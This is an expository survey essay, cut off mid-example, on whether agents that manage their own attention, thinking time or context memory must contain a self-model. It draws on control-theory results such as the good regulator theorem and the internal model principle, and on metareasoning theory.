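# Does controlling one's own computation force an agent to build a self-model?

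## What it means to control one's computation and to have a self-model

In artificial intelligence and cognitive science, an agent is a system, such as a person, an animal or a program, that takes in information and chooses actions. Because its attention, time and memory are limited, an agent must also choose what to attend to, how long to deliberate and what to remember. In making these choices, it controls its own computation. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether an agent can do this well without a self-model, meaning information inside the agent about its own states or processes, which it uses to predict or to choose. Nobody has published a theorem that settles the question directly. The question is hard to settle partly because "control", "self-model" and "force" each have several meanings.

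### Three agents that ration their own resources

*The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (Wilterson and Graziano, 2021) gives the simplest example, a toy model in which a neural network plays catch on a grid of ten by ten pixels. A ball falls one row per time step, and the network has to get a paddle under it. Over most of the grid the ball is hard to pick out, because every pixel without the ball turns black or grey at random on each step. Only a window of three by three pixels is free of this noise. The network controls both the paddle and the window, which it shifts one square in any of eight directions at each step. It gains half a point if the ball is inside the window and loses half a point if it is not. In one version of the experiment, the network also receives a second grid, which marks the window's current position with nine black pixels but contains no information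 about the ball. The window's position determines which part of the input the network can process well, which is roughly what psychologists mean by attention, although one could object that the window is more like an eye than a computation.

Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, studied programs that play the board games Hex and Go against a clock. A planner chooses moves by simulating possible continuations of the game. More simulations give better moves but use more time. In Speed Hex, a second, much lighter network called the gating policy chooses whether to run 2, 8, 32 or 128 simulations before each move, and each simulation uses one tick of the clock. When the clock runs out, a fallback policy chooses moves without searching. The gating policy's inputs are the board, the remaining time, some intermediate features from inside the planner, and the planner's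 estimate of how good the position is. Muppidi and colleagues describe what the planner supplies as a compressed summary of its own confidence. This slightly overstates it, because the estimate is about the board and nothing marks it as information about the planner.

The third agent is a language model whose memory fills up during a long task. It keeps its notes, files and search results in its context, the limited amount of text it can read at once. Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, divide the context into blocks and give the model two extra tools. One archives a block, leaving a short summary in its place and the exact text in storage, and the other deletes a block permanently. If the context exceeds its limit, the surrounding software disables all ordinary tools until the model has made room. The model therefore controls what stays in its working memory.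 It gets its information from a dashboard that lists each block's size, age and status and the space remaining. When Xu and colleagues removed the dashboard and asked four models how large their contexts were, the models' median errors ranged from 43 to 84 percent of the true size. *Agentic Memory* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with six tools, including ones for adding, updating and deleting stored entries.

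In all three cases, engineers supplied the information about the agent's own state. When the catch player had the second grid, it did not have to work out where its window was, and the assistant did not have to count its tokens (the word fragments that make up a language model's text). It is easier to show that such information helps an agent than to show that the agent has to build it.

### Object level and meta level

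An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. For language-model agents, the survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) defines a policy as a map from the current context to a probability for each available action. Some of the assistant's available actions affect the task, such as sending an email, and others affect the assistant itself, such as archiving a block.

The computations that work on the task are usually called the object level, and the process that chooses among them the meta level. The psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, borrowed these terms from logic to describe how people manage their own learning. In their scheme, the meta level monitors the object level by receiving information from it and controls it by sending instructions. A student revising for an exam judges how well she knows an item, compares that with the mastery she is aiming for,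 and either keeps studying or moves on. Her judgement guides this choice even when it is badly wrong. In one of their experiments, students had to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall everything, but they later recalled only 49 percent.

Speed Hex fits the scheme, with the planner on the object level and the gating policy above it. In the catch player and the assistant, a single network makes both kinds of choice, so the levels are best understood as roles that a system can fill with one mechanism or two. Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* that human-like minds in general use a single mechanism, and that thinking about one's own thinking differs from other thinking only in its subject.

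Nelson and Narens stipulate that the meta level contains a dynamic model of the object level, and they cite Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem about regulators to support the claim that it must. Adopting their definition would settle in advance whether controlling one's own computation requires a self-model. Here, "meta level" means only whatever chooses among computations, whether or not it contains a model.

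### Five grades of self-representation

On the definition given at the start, a self-model can be very slight or very rich. One example shows the range. Suppose the assistant has room for 128,000 tokens and has nearly used them up. It might contain any of the following:

1. **A signal that varies with the internal state.** A flag goes up when the memory is almost full. The flag carries no amount.
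2. **An estimate of that state.** About 120,000 of the 128,000 tokens are in use.
3. **A model that predicts how the state will change.** Opening the next file will add 15,000 tokens and overflow the memory, unless the old inbox export goes first.
4. **A representation of the state as one's own.** "My memory is nearly full", as opposed to "memory store 7 is nearly full".
5. **A placing of oneself in the world.** "I am a program whose memory is nearly full", together with what follows from it: that programs run on machines, that people set their limits, and that someone could raise this one.

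An agent can have an estimate of its own state without representing that state as its own. Suppose a status page lists the memory use of ten assistants. One assistant reads that number 7 is at 94 percent and keeps loading files, because it doesn't know that it is number 7. Now suppose a gauge of its memory use is connected directly to its archiving tool. The assistant will clear space at the right moments, but it still won't represent the memory as its own. In the examples Laird and colleagues give, such as "I struggle with math", the "I" is part of what the agent represents. What AI safety researchers call situational awareness goes further, because the agent also represents its place in the world.

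An agent need not go through these steps in order. Any current language model can produce the sentence "I am a program with a limited memory", because it has learned from a lot of text about language models. But the models that Xu and colleagues tested misjudged their own contexts by about half when they had no dashboard. They had something like the general knowledge at the top of the list, but no decent estimate of their particular state.

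### Explicit and implicit representation

Information can also steer an agent without being available for anything else. *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes an example from the AI company Anthropic's documentation, in which software replaces older tool results with placeholders when the context exceeds a threshold. The software has to measure the context to apply this rule, but unless it also passes the measurement to the language model, the model cannot use it to answer a question about its memory or to decide against opening a large file.

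That suggests calling a representation explicit if one can read the information out of the system and other parts of the system can use it for new purposes. A representation that only a single routine can use is implicit, and there are degrees in between.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose criteria for saying that a neural network contains a model of the world. These criteria can be applied to the first part of the test by treating the agent's own state as the "world". A simple function, typically a linear one, must recover the modelled quantity from the network's internal activity. This function is called a probe, and it must be simple because a complicated probe might compute the quantity itself. Researchers then intervene on the activity to test whether the network's output depends on it. For the model to count as learned, no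 equally simple function may recover the same quantity from the network's input. The catch player with the second grid fails this last condition because its window's position is already laid out in the input, so finding the position inside the network would reveal little about what the network had built. Li and colleagues consider only representations of a state and leave the effects of actions to later work, so their criteria can be used to identify an estimate but not a predictive model.

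*FoAViS* (Hassler, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a more interesting example, a vision system that takes four glimpses of a picture, each sharp at the centre and coarse towards the edges. It gathers the results in a memory laid out like a map, and a small component called the policy head chooses where to look next. The system came to avoid places it had recently looked at, although its training did not reward this. The memory is the policy head's only input, so it must carry some trace of which places the system has already seen clearly. The training signal for gaze never reaches the memory, which learns only from the task of recognising what is in the picture. The policy head therefore chooses where to look using a trace that formed for recognition, which is what the second part of the test requires. As a self-representation, the trace is somewhere between a signal and an estimate.

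Laird and colleagues imagine a fully explicit case in which a program playing the word game Wordle retrieves "tripe" from memory, along with reports that the word is uncommon and very familiar. The program uses this familiarity, a fact about its own memory, as evidence about the game. It infers that an uncommon word could only be so familiar if it had been an earlier answer, and discards "tripe".

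Where one draws the agent's boundary affects all of this. The dashboard is the assistant's own explicit representation of its memory if the assistant includes the software around the language model, but it is an instrument the assistant reads if the assistant is the language model alone. Either boundary is defensible, but switching between them partway through an argument can make it seem that an agent built something its engineers supplied.

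### Three things "force" can mean

The strongest claim is that every possible controller needs a self-model. Establishing this takes a proof, and a single counterexample would refute it. The crudest version of the claim has easy counterexamples. A program that runs 128 simulations before every Hex move has a rule for how long to think but uses no information about itself; Muppidi and colleagues used programs like this as baselines. One can reply that a fixed schedule is not really control. But that reply defines control as responding to the state of what one controls, which already assumes a good part of the conclusion.

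A weaker claim is that no controller can do *well* without a self-model. Supporting it requires a stated task, a measure of success, and either a bound on performance without self-information or an experiment that removes that information. In Speed Hex, the gating policy had an expected score of 0.58, against 0.43 for the best fixed number of simulations, which shows the value of adapting one's thinking time. But the result doesn't show the value of self-information, because the gating policy also saw the board, and a difficult board is a reason to think longer whatever the state of the planner. Xu and colleagues tested self-information more directly. When they removed the dashboard but kept the archiving tools, the number of solved tasks fell from 38 to 28 out of 75. This kind of experiment shows that one agent relied on the information, but a cleverer agent might have managed without it.

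Only a theorem can rule that out, and Xu and colleagues prove one for a stylised version of the full memory. The memory holds $n$ blocks and is over its limit. One block is $\kappa$ times as large as each of the others and will never be needed again, while the agent will need every one of the small blocks later. Archiving the large block solves the problem at once; otherwise $\kappa$ small ones have to go. If the agent has $I$ bits of information about which block is the large one, then the number $Z$ of useful blocks it puts away satisfies, on average,

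$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \ge \kappa\left(1 - \frac{I+1}{\nu}\right), \qquad \nu = \log_2\frac{n-\kappa}{\kappa},$$

provided that $\kappa$ is a whole number of at least 2 and less than $n/2$. (If the right-hand side is negative, the bound is zero.) Take 1,028 blocks, one of them four times the size of the rest, so that $\nu = 8$. With no information the agent puts away at least 3.5 useful blocks on average, out of a worst case of 4. With three bits the bound falls to 2. A complete list of sizes identifies the large block, and the loss is zero. No ingenuity gets round this, since the bound holds for every policy. What it demands, though, is information about block sizes, which is an estimate at most, and it leaves open whether the agent works the sizes out or reads them off a screen.

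In the third sense of "force", training tends to produce a self-model whether or not the agent needs one. Evidence for this has to come from examining the insides of trained systems, preferably many of them. A theorem about the best possible agent is little help, because training may never find that agent. Conversely, a structure that appears in every trained network may be a by-product that doesn't contribute to performance. The gaze behaviour in *FoAViS* is evidence of this third kind. So is a result from Xu and colleagues, who trained a language model to manage its own context. As its task scores rose, the model also became better at recognising, without the dashboard, when its context needed attention, although the reward included nothing for that ability.

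### The simple case for yes, and for no

Suppose an agent should keep everything while its memory has room and drop something when it is full. An agent that acts correctly in both cases acts differently in each, so something on the path from memory to action must also differ. This argument comes close to proving that the agent has a signal of whether its memory is full.

Defenders of self-models draw their best analogy from the body. The brain keeps a running model of where the limbs are and how they are jointed, and Wilterson and Graziano point out that controlling movement is virtually impossible without it. Defenders expect the same to be true of attention. *The attention schema theory*, a 2015 statement of this view, argues that attention is complex and variable, that a brain must control its own attention, and that efficient control needs an internal model, so the brain almost certainly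 has a model of attention. The argument depends mostly on the premise that efficient control needs an internal model. Wilterson and Graziano call this a general principle in engineering, but Li and colleagues find the premises of Conant and Ashby's theorem highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

The argument that controlling computation doesn't require a self-model starts with the thermostat, which keeps a room at the right temperature without any concept of itself. Software that clears old tool results at a threshold controls memory in the same way. Slightly more complex controllers don't obviously need a self-model either. In *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026), a lightweight table-based learner decides when a language-model agent retrieves, consolidates or forgets memories. It compares options by how well they have worked, and its only feedback is whether each task succeeded.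 With one language model, it raised average success across six benchmarks by 2.6 to 4.2 percentage points over an existing memory system. Its table records which memory operations work well in which situations, and it needs no concept of the agent to use those records. The philosopher Proust (2019) makes a similar argument about minds, using studies of development, the brain and animal behaviour to argue that an agent can reliably monitor its own cognitive activity without representing its mental states *as* mental states.

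These two arguments could both be right. The first establishes that control needs a signal, but only suggests that it needs a predictive model. The second is that control doesn't require representing anything as one's own. What remains in dispute is whether control requires an estimate or a predictive model. The thermostat is also an unusually easy case, because heat always remedies cold, so one bit about the room is enough to decide what to do. An assistant with a full memory has to choose which block to discard, and the warning flag is the same whichever block it will need an hour later.

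## What control theory proves about regulators and models

Other researchers besides Nelson and Narens have rested the case for an internal model on a theorem. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, collects papers from psychology, neuroscience and robotics, including one by Graziano and colleagues, that cite either Conant and Ashby's theorem or a later result, the internal model principle, in support of internal models. Both results concern regulators, systems that act to keep another system, or themselves, within a wanted range. Whether they support self-models depends on what "model" means in their proofs and on whether the regulated system can be part of the same agent as the regulator.

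### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, work with three variables. $S$ is the state of the system, $R$ is what the regulator does, and $Z$ is the outcome, which $S$ and $R$ determine together. $S$ varies at random with fixed probabilities. A regulator is a rule that gives, for each value of $S$, the probability of each action $R$. It succeeds to the extent that it makes the outcome predictable, which Conant and Ashby measure by the entropy of $Z$:

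$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

The entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcomes spread out. It doesn't measure whether the outcome is desirable, so by this standard a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit is excellent. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) takes this example from an earlier primer.

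For example, a memory buffer might end each step with a surplus $S$ of 0, 1 or 2 blocks more than it should hold, each equally likely. The regulator archives $R$ blocks, which leaves a surplus of $Z = S - R$. If the regulator archives nothing, the entropy of $Z$ is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits.

The main step of the proof is that a regulator with the lowest possible entropy never lets the same state lead to two different outcomes. For example, suppose a regulator archives exactly the surplus when it is 0 or 1, but tosses a coin between archiving one block and two when it is 2. The leftover surplus is then 0 with probability 5/6 and 1 with probability 1/6, so its entropy is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always archives two blocks when the surplus is 2, the entropy drops to zero. Moving probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers the entropy, so a regulator that can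 still do this cannot be optimal.

An optimal regulator may choose at random among actions that all lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby regard this as needless complexity, so they keep only one action for each state of the system. The regulator's action is then a function of that state, $R = h(S)$, which makes the simplest optimal regulator, in their sense, a model of the system.

In the buffer, $h(S) = S$, so the regulator archives one block for each excess block. A wire from a gauge to the archiving tool could carry out this rule. The rule fully meets the definition of a model, even though it contains nothing about how the buffer fills up or what will happen to it next.

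The definition looks worse if the buffer is changed slightly. Suppose the software ignores any order to archive blocks that are not surplus, so that $Z = \max(S - R, 0)$. A regulator that orders two blocks archived at every step now also achieves zero entropy. Its action is a constant function of $S$, so it counts as a model of the buffer even though it never responds to it. Thobani makes the same point with a golf green sloped so that every putt goes in. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator and, under the definition, a "model" of where the hole is.

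### What the critics found wrong with it

Conant and Ashby's title makes a claim about *every* good regulator, but their proof doesn't establish it. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, credit two blog posts with noticing this, one by the mathematician John Baez in 2016 and one by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth in 2021. Conant and Ashby themselves concede in their comments on the theorem that other regulators may be just as successful, but call them unnecessarily complex. Thobani doubts that the other regulators are unnecessarily complex, since it can take more work to build a device without noise than one with some.

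Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator knows $S$ perfectly, which real regulators seldom do. As a reader of *A Straightforward Explanation* remarked, an ordinary thermostat measures the temperature of the room, which is the outcome, and not the weather outside, which is the disturbance. Conant and Ashby call this kind of regulation error-controlled and consider it inferior because the regulator can't respond until something has gone wrong. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain reacts to a fall in blood temperature, but nerves in the skin normally detect the cold air first. Software that clears an agent's memory only after an overflow is error-controlled, while software that checks the size of a file before opening it is not.

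The theorem's main weakness as evidence about self-models is that its "model" contains so little. Nelson and Narens wanted the meta level to have a dynamic model of the object level so that it could anticipate it, but the theorem's regulator only has to match an action to the present state. Even if $S$ is the state of the agent's own memory, the theorem proves at most that the agent has a signal that varies with that state, and the constant rule shows that sometimes the agent doesn't need even a signal.

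### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth wanted to find conditions under which a regulator must contain a model. Suppose first that the regulator sees only some data $X$ that bear on $S$. From these data it could compute the posterior $P(S \mid X)$, the probability of each state given the data. An optimal regulator can base its decision on the posterior alone. But this shows only that the regulator is equivalent to one that computes the posterior, because a lookup table from data to actions could behave identically without computing any probabilities.

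The repair is to put a delay and a bottleneck between the data and the decision. The regulator receives $X$, stores a summary $M$, and loses the rest. Later it receives further data $Y$, which determine what decision problem it faces, and it chooses its action using only $M$ and $Y$. $M$ should contain as little information as possible without making any decision worse. Wentworth also requires the possible problems to vary enough that, for any two different posteriors over $S$, the best action differs for at least one value of $Y$.

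The proof then has two halves. If two sets of data lead to the same posterior, they call for the same action in every later problem, and storing different summaries for them would waste space. If they lead to different posteriors, some later problem has a different best action for each, so a regulator that stored the same summary for both would sometimes choose badly. Hence

$$M(x) = M(x') \iff P(S \mid x) = P(S \mid x').$$

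The summary can encode the posterior in any way, but it must make exactly the same distinctions. Theorems about agents that perform well on many goals also depend on the variety of tasks the agent may face.

The proof allows $S$ to be a fact about the agent itself. Suppose an assistant finishes a long calculation and deletes its working to save space. $S$ is whether it made a mistake, and $X$ is the working. Later a user wants the answer, and the assistant must decide whether to check it. An undetected mistake loses 1 point, a check loses $c$ points and always catches any mistake, and $Y$ is the value of $c$. If the working implied a probability $q$ of a mistake, the assistant should check when $q > c$. If $c$ were always 0.5, the assistant would need to store only one bit, recording whether $q$ was above 0.5. But if $c$ can be anything between 0 and 1, it has to store $q$ itself. Otherwise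 it might be unable to tell whether $q$ was 0.20 or 0.23, and it would need to know that to decide whether to check when $c$ is 0.21.

Wentworth's theorem is about regulators in general, so applying it to the agent's own state is an inference. If that inference is right, an optimal agent under these conditions needs an *estimate* of its own state, which is a grade above the signal. When the relevant state is in the future, such as how full the memory will be after the next download, the summary must contain a forecast.

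The theorem's conditions are demanding, however. An agent has no reason to store what it can look up when it has to decide, and it can often look up its own state. The assistant that Xu and colleagues equipped with a dashboard could read the size of each block at any time. The theorem therefore applies best to facts about past processing that has left no other trace. It also assumes perfect decisions and the smallest possible memory. An agent with spare memory could store its full working and estimate the chance of an error only when asked. An agent whose decisions are good but not perfect could round $q$ to the nearest tenth, and the proof gives no bound on how much it could round.

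### The internal model principle

Wentworth's regulator makes one decision, but control engineers more often study regulators that act repeatedly. Francis and Wonham published the internal model principle for such regulators in 1976. As Ruffini (2025) summarises it in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, the classical result is that, in a linear system, a controller that completely and robustly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. There are comparable results for nonlinear systems under extra assumptions, but no equally general theorem.

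A simple example shows why the copy is necessary, and it happens to involve an agent that controls its own thinking time. Under its present load, the agent would take 10 seconds to respond. It is supposed to take 4. It can cut its deliberation by $u$ seconds, so its response time is $y = 10 - u$, but it has no information about the load and can only observe how long each response took. After each one it adds half of the error to $u$:

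$$u_{t+1} = u_t + \tfrac{1}{2}(y_t - 4)$$

If $u$ starts at 0, the response times are 10, 7, 5.5, 4.75 and 4.375 seconds. The error halves each time, and $u$ approaches 6. Engineers call this kind of controller an integrator because $u$ is a running total of past errors.

If the controller instead keeps no running total and sets $u$ to half of the latest error, response time settles at 8 seconds. It can't settle at 4 because the error would then be zero, so the controller would cut nothing and the response would take 10 seconds again. Holding response time at 4 requires keeping $u$ at 6 when the error is zero, which the running total does. The total also has a fixed relation to the load, which always equals $u + 4$ once the error is zero. At that point, the rule for the controller with the running total reduces to $u_{t+1} = u_t$, the same law that a constant load obeys.

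If the load instead grows by one second at every step, the same integrator lags and settles at 6 seconds. The controller must store a second number, for the rate of growth, to remove the remaining error. The copy of the disturbance that the controller needs becomes more complicated as the disturbance does.

So this agent can control how long it thinks with one stored number, which models the disturbance, not the agent. The controller also embodies a fact about the agent, that cutting deliberation shortens the response. Its designer put that fact into the sign of the update rule, and it stays the same whatever the agent is doing. This is at best a trivial model of the agent, because nothing in the controller's state varies with that fact.

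Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out the assumptions behind a more abstract version of the principle. An environment produces disturbances, a plant (the thing under control) responds to them, and a controller observes the plant. They assume that the three eventually reach the target states and stay there, whatever state they start in, and that the controller's next state then depends only on its present state. They define one system as a model of another if a map takes every state of the modelled system to a state of the model, and applying the map before or after a time step gives the same result. Under these assumptions, the controller models the whole system of environment, plant and controller. Concluding that it models the environment in particular requires a further assumption, that each state of the environment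 goes with exactly one state of the whole system, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to motivate.

Because the whole system includes the controller, this result implies that the controller models itself, but only in the sense that anything does. The map discards the environment and the plant and keeps the controller's state. Baltieri and colleagues also stress that the map belongs to an engineer's description of the system. It need not correspond to any mechanism inside the controller.

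The requirement that the controller run on its own once it has reached the target is also stronger than it looks. If the plant is noisy and the target allows some margin, the controller has to keep reacting to stay within that margin. Even in the noiseless example above, the error never quite reaches zero. *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle* (2025) makes the same criticism and adds that the principle applies only to the good states, so it doesn't establish what a controller must contain to reach them from a bad one.

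Other systems satisfy the definition of a model too easily. *Seven ways* describes two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. Each is a model of the other by the principle's standard, though hitting one with a hammer would not affect the other. Thobani imagines a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. The first wave either throws the rock up the beach or drags it to the seabed, and it stays there. Radioactive decay inside the rock serves as a clock. The rock's position and the time together determine the current wave's height, so the rock qualifies as a model of the waves, although nothing in the rock uses this information. A reader commenting on *The Internal Model Principle*, a blog post explaining the abstract theorem, asked whether the theorem simply assumes its conclusion. The post's author more or less agreed, adding that the theorem's originators think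 its assumptions hold for real controllers.

Thobani concludes that a genuine model must yield predictions that an agent can use to guide its actions. The rock doesn't meet that standard. The integrator does better, because its stored number determines how much deliberation the agent cuts, but the information it carries is about the load.

### How many bits a regulator needs

A different approach is to leave the word "model" aside and measure how much information an action carries about the state it acts on. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a bound of this kind, which *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (December 2025) explains from their 2004 paper. Let $X$ be the initial state of a system, $A$ the action, and $Y$ the final state. The reduction in entropy, $\Delta H = H(X) - H(Y)$, satisfies

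$$\Delta H \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max} + I(X;A).$$

The first term on the right is the greatest reduction that a "blind" policy, whose action is independent of the state, could achieve. The second is the mutual information between state and action, which is the number of bits that knowing one provides about the other. Earplugs, for example, reduce noise blindly, while noise-cancelling headphones measure the sound and produce its inverse. Every bit of reduction the headphones achieve beyond the blind maximum requires at least one bit of information about the sound.

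The bound distinguishes the two buffer regulators, which the 1970 theorem treats alike. When $Z = S - R$, no blind policy reduces the entropy, because subtracting an unrelated number can't make the surplus more predictable. Reducing the entropy from 1.58 bits to zero therefore takes at least 1.58 bits of information about the buffer, which is the amount the copying rule uses. When the software ignores excessive orders, the constant rule achieves the whole reduction blindly, and the bound requires no information. If the buffer is the agent's own memory, the bound gives the minimum information the agent needs about itself. It has much the same form as Xu and colleagues' bound on the useful blocks that an agent archives by mistake.

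The bound limits how much a regulator can reduce entropy with a given amount of information, but it doesn't guarantee that reduction. In an example from the December 2025 post, a computer picks a random string of five bits, and a player tries to match it. If the player succeeds, the computer outputs five zeros; otherwise it outputs its own string. The best blind guess leaves an output entropy of 4.94 bits. Seeing one bit of the string before guessing lowers this only to 4.85, seeing two lowers it to 4.63, and seeing all five lowers it to zero. A player who sees the whole string and enters the opposite of each bit has five bits of mutual information but does worse than a blind player. The theorem also doesn't specify where the information is kept. A direct connection from the gauge to the archiving tool satisfies it without any memory or prediction, so once again it supports only the need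 for a signal.

Ruffini's own theorem replaces probabilities with the lengths of computer programs. The world and the regulator are both programs, and the regulator is good if the world's output has a shorter description with the regulator switched on than with it off. Call the reduction $\Delta$ bits. Ruffini gives every world-regulator pair a prior probability that halves with each extra bit in its description. Among the pairs that could have produced the observed output, the upper bound on a pair's probability roughly halves with each bit by which the information shared between world and regulator falls short of $\Delta$. Unrelated pairs are therefore unlikely under this prior, but still possible. For example, a regulator that simply holds the output at zero could shorten the description by many bits while sharing almost no information with the world.

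### A theorem that covers every good regulator

Virgo and colleagues accept that many agents succeed with no apparent model, and they look for a theorem that holds for those agents too. They treat an agent and its environment as two coupled machines. At each step, the agent acts based on its state $x$, the environment's state $y$ changes, and the agent's state changes in response to a sensor reading. An observer picks a *good set* of pairs $(x, y)$ that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a nonempty *regulating set* $Q$ that is closed, which means that a pair in $Q$ is always followed by another pair in $Q$. An agent and environment that start in $Q$ therefore succeed forever.

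From $Q$ one can read off a *belief map*, which assigns to each state of the agent the environment states that $Q$ allows alongside it:

$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in Q\,\}.$$

An observer can interpret an agent in state $x$ as believing that the environment's state is in $\psi(x)$. This interpretation is reasonable only if the beliefs change as a reasoner's would. A reasoner who starts with the belief $\psi(x)$ and learns the action and the sensor reading can work out which environment states are now possible. Because $Q$ is closed, each of those states occurs in $Q$ together with the agent's new state, so the agent's new belief includes all of them. The new belief may also include states that the reasoner could have ruled out, which Virgo and colleagues count as permissible forgetting. Because $Q$ lies inside the good set, every belief along the way implies that the agent is succeeding.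 The converse also holds, so an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it consistent beliefs of this kind about its environment.

The integrator is a convenient case because its regulating set contains every pair in which $u$ equals the load minus 4. An observer can attribute to it the belief that the load is 10 when $u = 6$, and 12 when $u = 8$.

The theorem needs few assumptions because it allows the beliefs to be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop. It has only one state, so an observer can attribute only one belief to it, namely that the door and everything around it are in some state from which the door will stay open. That belief may be complicated, but it never changes. A detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects is at the other extreme, because the beliefs an observer attributes to the detective change with each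 discovery. Most agents lie somewhere in between. Virgo and colleagues do not yet have a way to measure how trivial a model is, and they insist that the beliefs belong to the observer's interpretation as much as to the agent. Different choices of the regulating set yield different beliefs for the same machine.

Since the good set consists of pairs, it can also describe an agent that regulates itself. A biologist might count as good every pair in which the animal's body temperature is healthy, whatever the weather. The theorem applies unchanged, and the beliefs it attributes to the agent are still about the environment. Virgo and colleagues draw the informal corollary that any system that regulates itself well has a model of its environment, which is nearly the opposite of what a defender of self-models would hope for. If an agent regulates itself by keeping its memory within bounds or its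 thinking within a deadline, the theorem attributes to it beliefs about incoming files and the difficulty of the work. It can't attribute beliefs about the agent's own state, because the belief map assigns only environment states.

### Drawing the boundary around the meta level

Virgo and colleagues let the observer decide where the agent ends, so their theorem may still apply to self-models if the observer draws the boundary around the meta level alone. In Speed Hex, the agent would then be the gating policy, and its environment would include the planner, the board and the clock. For a language model, the agent would be whatever decides which blocks to archive, and the blocks would be part of its environment. If this smaller agent is a good regulator, then by the theorem an observer can attribute to it beliefs about its environment, which includes the object level. Within the larger agent,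 those are beliefs that one part holds about another, and they may qualify as a self-model. This step is an inference. Virgo and colleagues don't split an agent in this way or discuss control of computation.

The attributed model may still be trivial. A program that runs 128 simulations before every move has a meta level with a single state, like the doorstop. Another buffer, whose fill level changes from step to step, shows when the meta level needs more than one state. This buffer can hold 0, 1 or 2 blocks. At each step, the controller either clears the buffer, leaving it empty, or waits while the object level adds a block. If the controller waits when the buffer already holds two blocks, the buffer overflows.

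If early clearing does no harm, the controller can clear the buffer at every step. It needs only one state, and its attributed belief never changes. But if clearing the buffer before it is full destroys useful work, the controller must repeatedly wait twice and then clear. If a gauge shows the fill level after each step, the controller needs only two states, "full" and "not full". Without a gauge, it must count steps. A machine without input needs at least three states to repeat a three-step cycle, and here each of the three corresponds to one fill level.

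| What counts as success | Gauge | Fewest states | Belief an observer can attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overflow | No | 1 | Always the same, so the model is trivial |
| No overflow and no early clearing | Yes | 2 | "Full" or "not full": a signal |
| No overflow and no early clearing | No | 3 | The exact fill level, one step after another: a simple predictive model |

The last row is a small proof that controlling one's own memory can require a predictive model of it. The counter's state moves in step with the buffer without any input from it, and the controller uses that state to choose when to clear the buffer, which Thobani's rock could not do. But the proof covers only this toy task. The model is also implicit, since the controller can't use the counter to work out what would happen if it cleared the buffer early. And the controller avoids errors only if the counter starts in step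 with the buffer. Otherwise, it will let the buffer overflow or clear it too early at least once before a clearing brings the two back into step. Virgo and colleagues' definition allows this because it requires only that *some* starting point leads to lasting success. An engineer would add a gauge, and the task would then no longer require the predictive model.

The controller's beliefs count as part of a self-model only because somebody has drawn the agent's boundary around both the controller and the buffer. If the controller managed a neighbouring agent's buffer instead, its states, its rule and the beliefs attributed to it would be the same.

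## Metareasoning: choosing which computations to run

Metareasoning is the choice of which computations to run and when to stop. A regulator in control theory has a target, such as an empty buffer or a response time of 4 seconds, but an agent deciding whether to think for longer usually has none. Further thought might improve its decision, but it takes time, and whether that time is well spent depends on what the agent would conclude. The standard theory comes from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), although the statistician I. J. Good had proposed controlling a chess program's search along these lines in 1968.

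The theory seems at first to require a self-model. To decide whether a computation is worth running, an agent apparently has to predict how it would change the agent's own beliefs. That would be a predictive model, one of the five grades of self-representation.

### The value of a computation

Russell and Wefald separate actions in the world from computations. At any moment, as *Rational Deployment of CSP Heuristics* (2011) summarises their set-up, one action has the highest expected payoff given what the agent currently believes. A computation provides information that may change which action that is. Let $b$ stand for the agent's current beliefs and $U(b)$ for the expected payoff of the action that looks best under them. Suppose the agent runs computation $c$, chooses optimally among any further computations, and eventually stops with beliefs $B$. The value of computation is

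$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b) = \mathbb{E}[U(B)] - U(b) - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}],$$

where the cost covers $c$ and everything the agent runs after it. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, credit this definition to Russell and Wefald. The agent should run whichever computation has the highest value, and act as soon as none has a positive one. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, defined a similar quantity and applied it to high-stakes medical decisions.

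Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, turned the problem into a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form for a series of choices in which each step depends only on the present state and the action taken. Theirs is a metalevel decision process, and it has these parts:

- **States.** A state is the list of results the agent has computed so far, which fixes its beliefs. One extra state marks the end.
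- **Actions.** The agent can run any available computation, or it can stop thinking and act.
- **Transitions.** Each computation has a probability of returning each possible result, given the results so far.
- **Rewards.** Every computation costs a fixed amount. When the agent stops, it receives the expected payoff of the action that then looks best.

Solving this process gives the best policy for thinking. The transitions are the part that looks like a self-model, because they describe how thinking will change the agent's beliefs.

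### One simulation

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and its success rate is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Before choosing, the agent may simulate the second action once. This is a small version of a problem that Hay and colleagues analyse.

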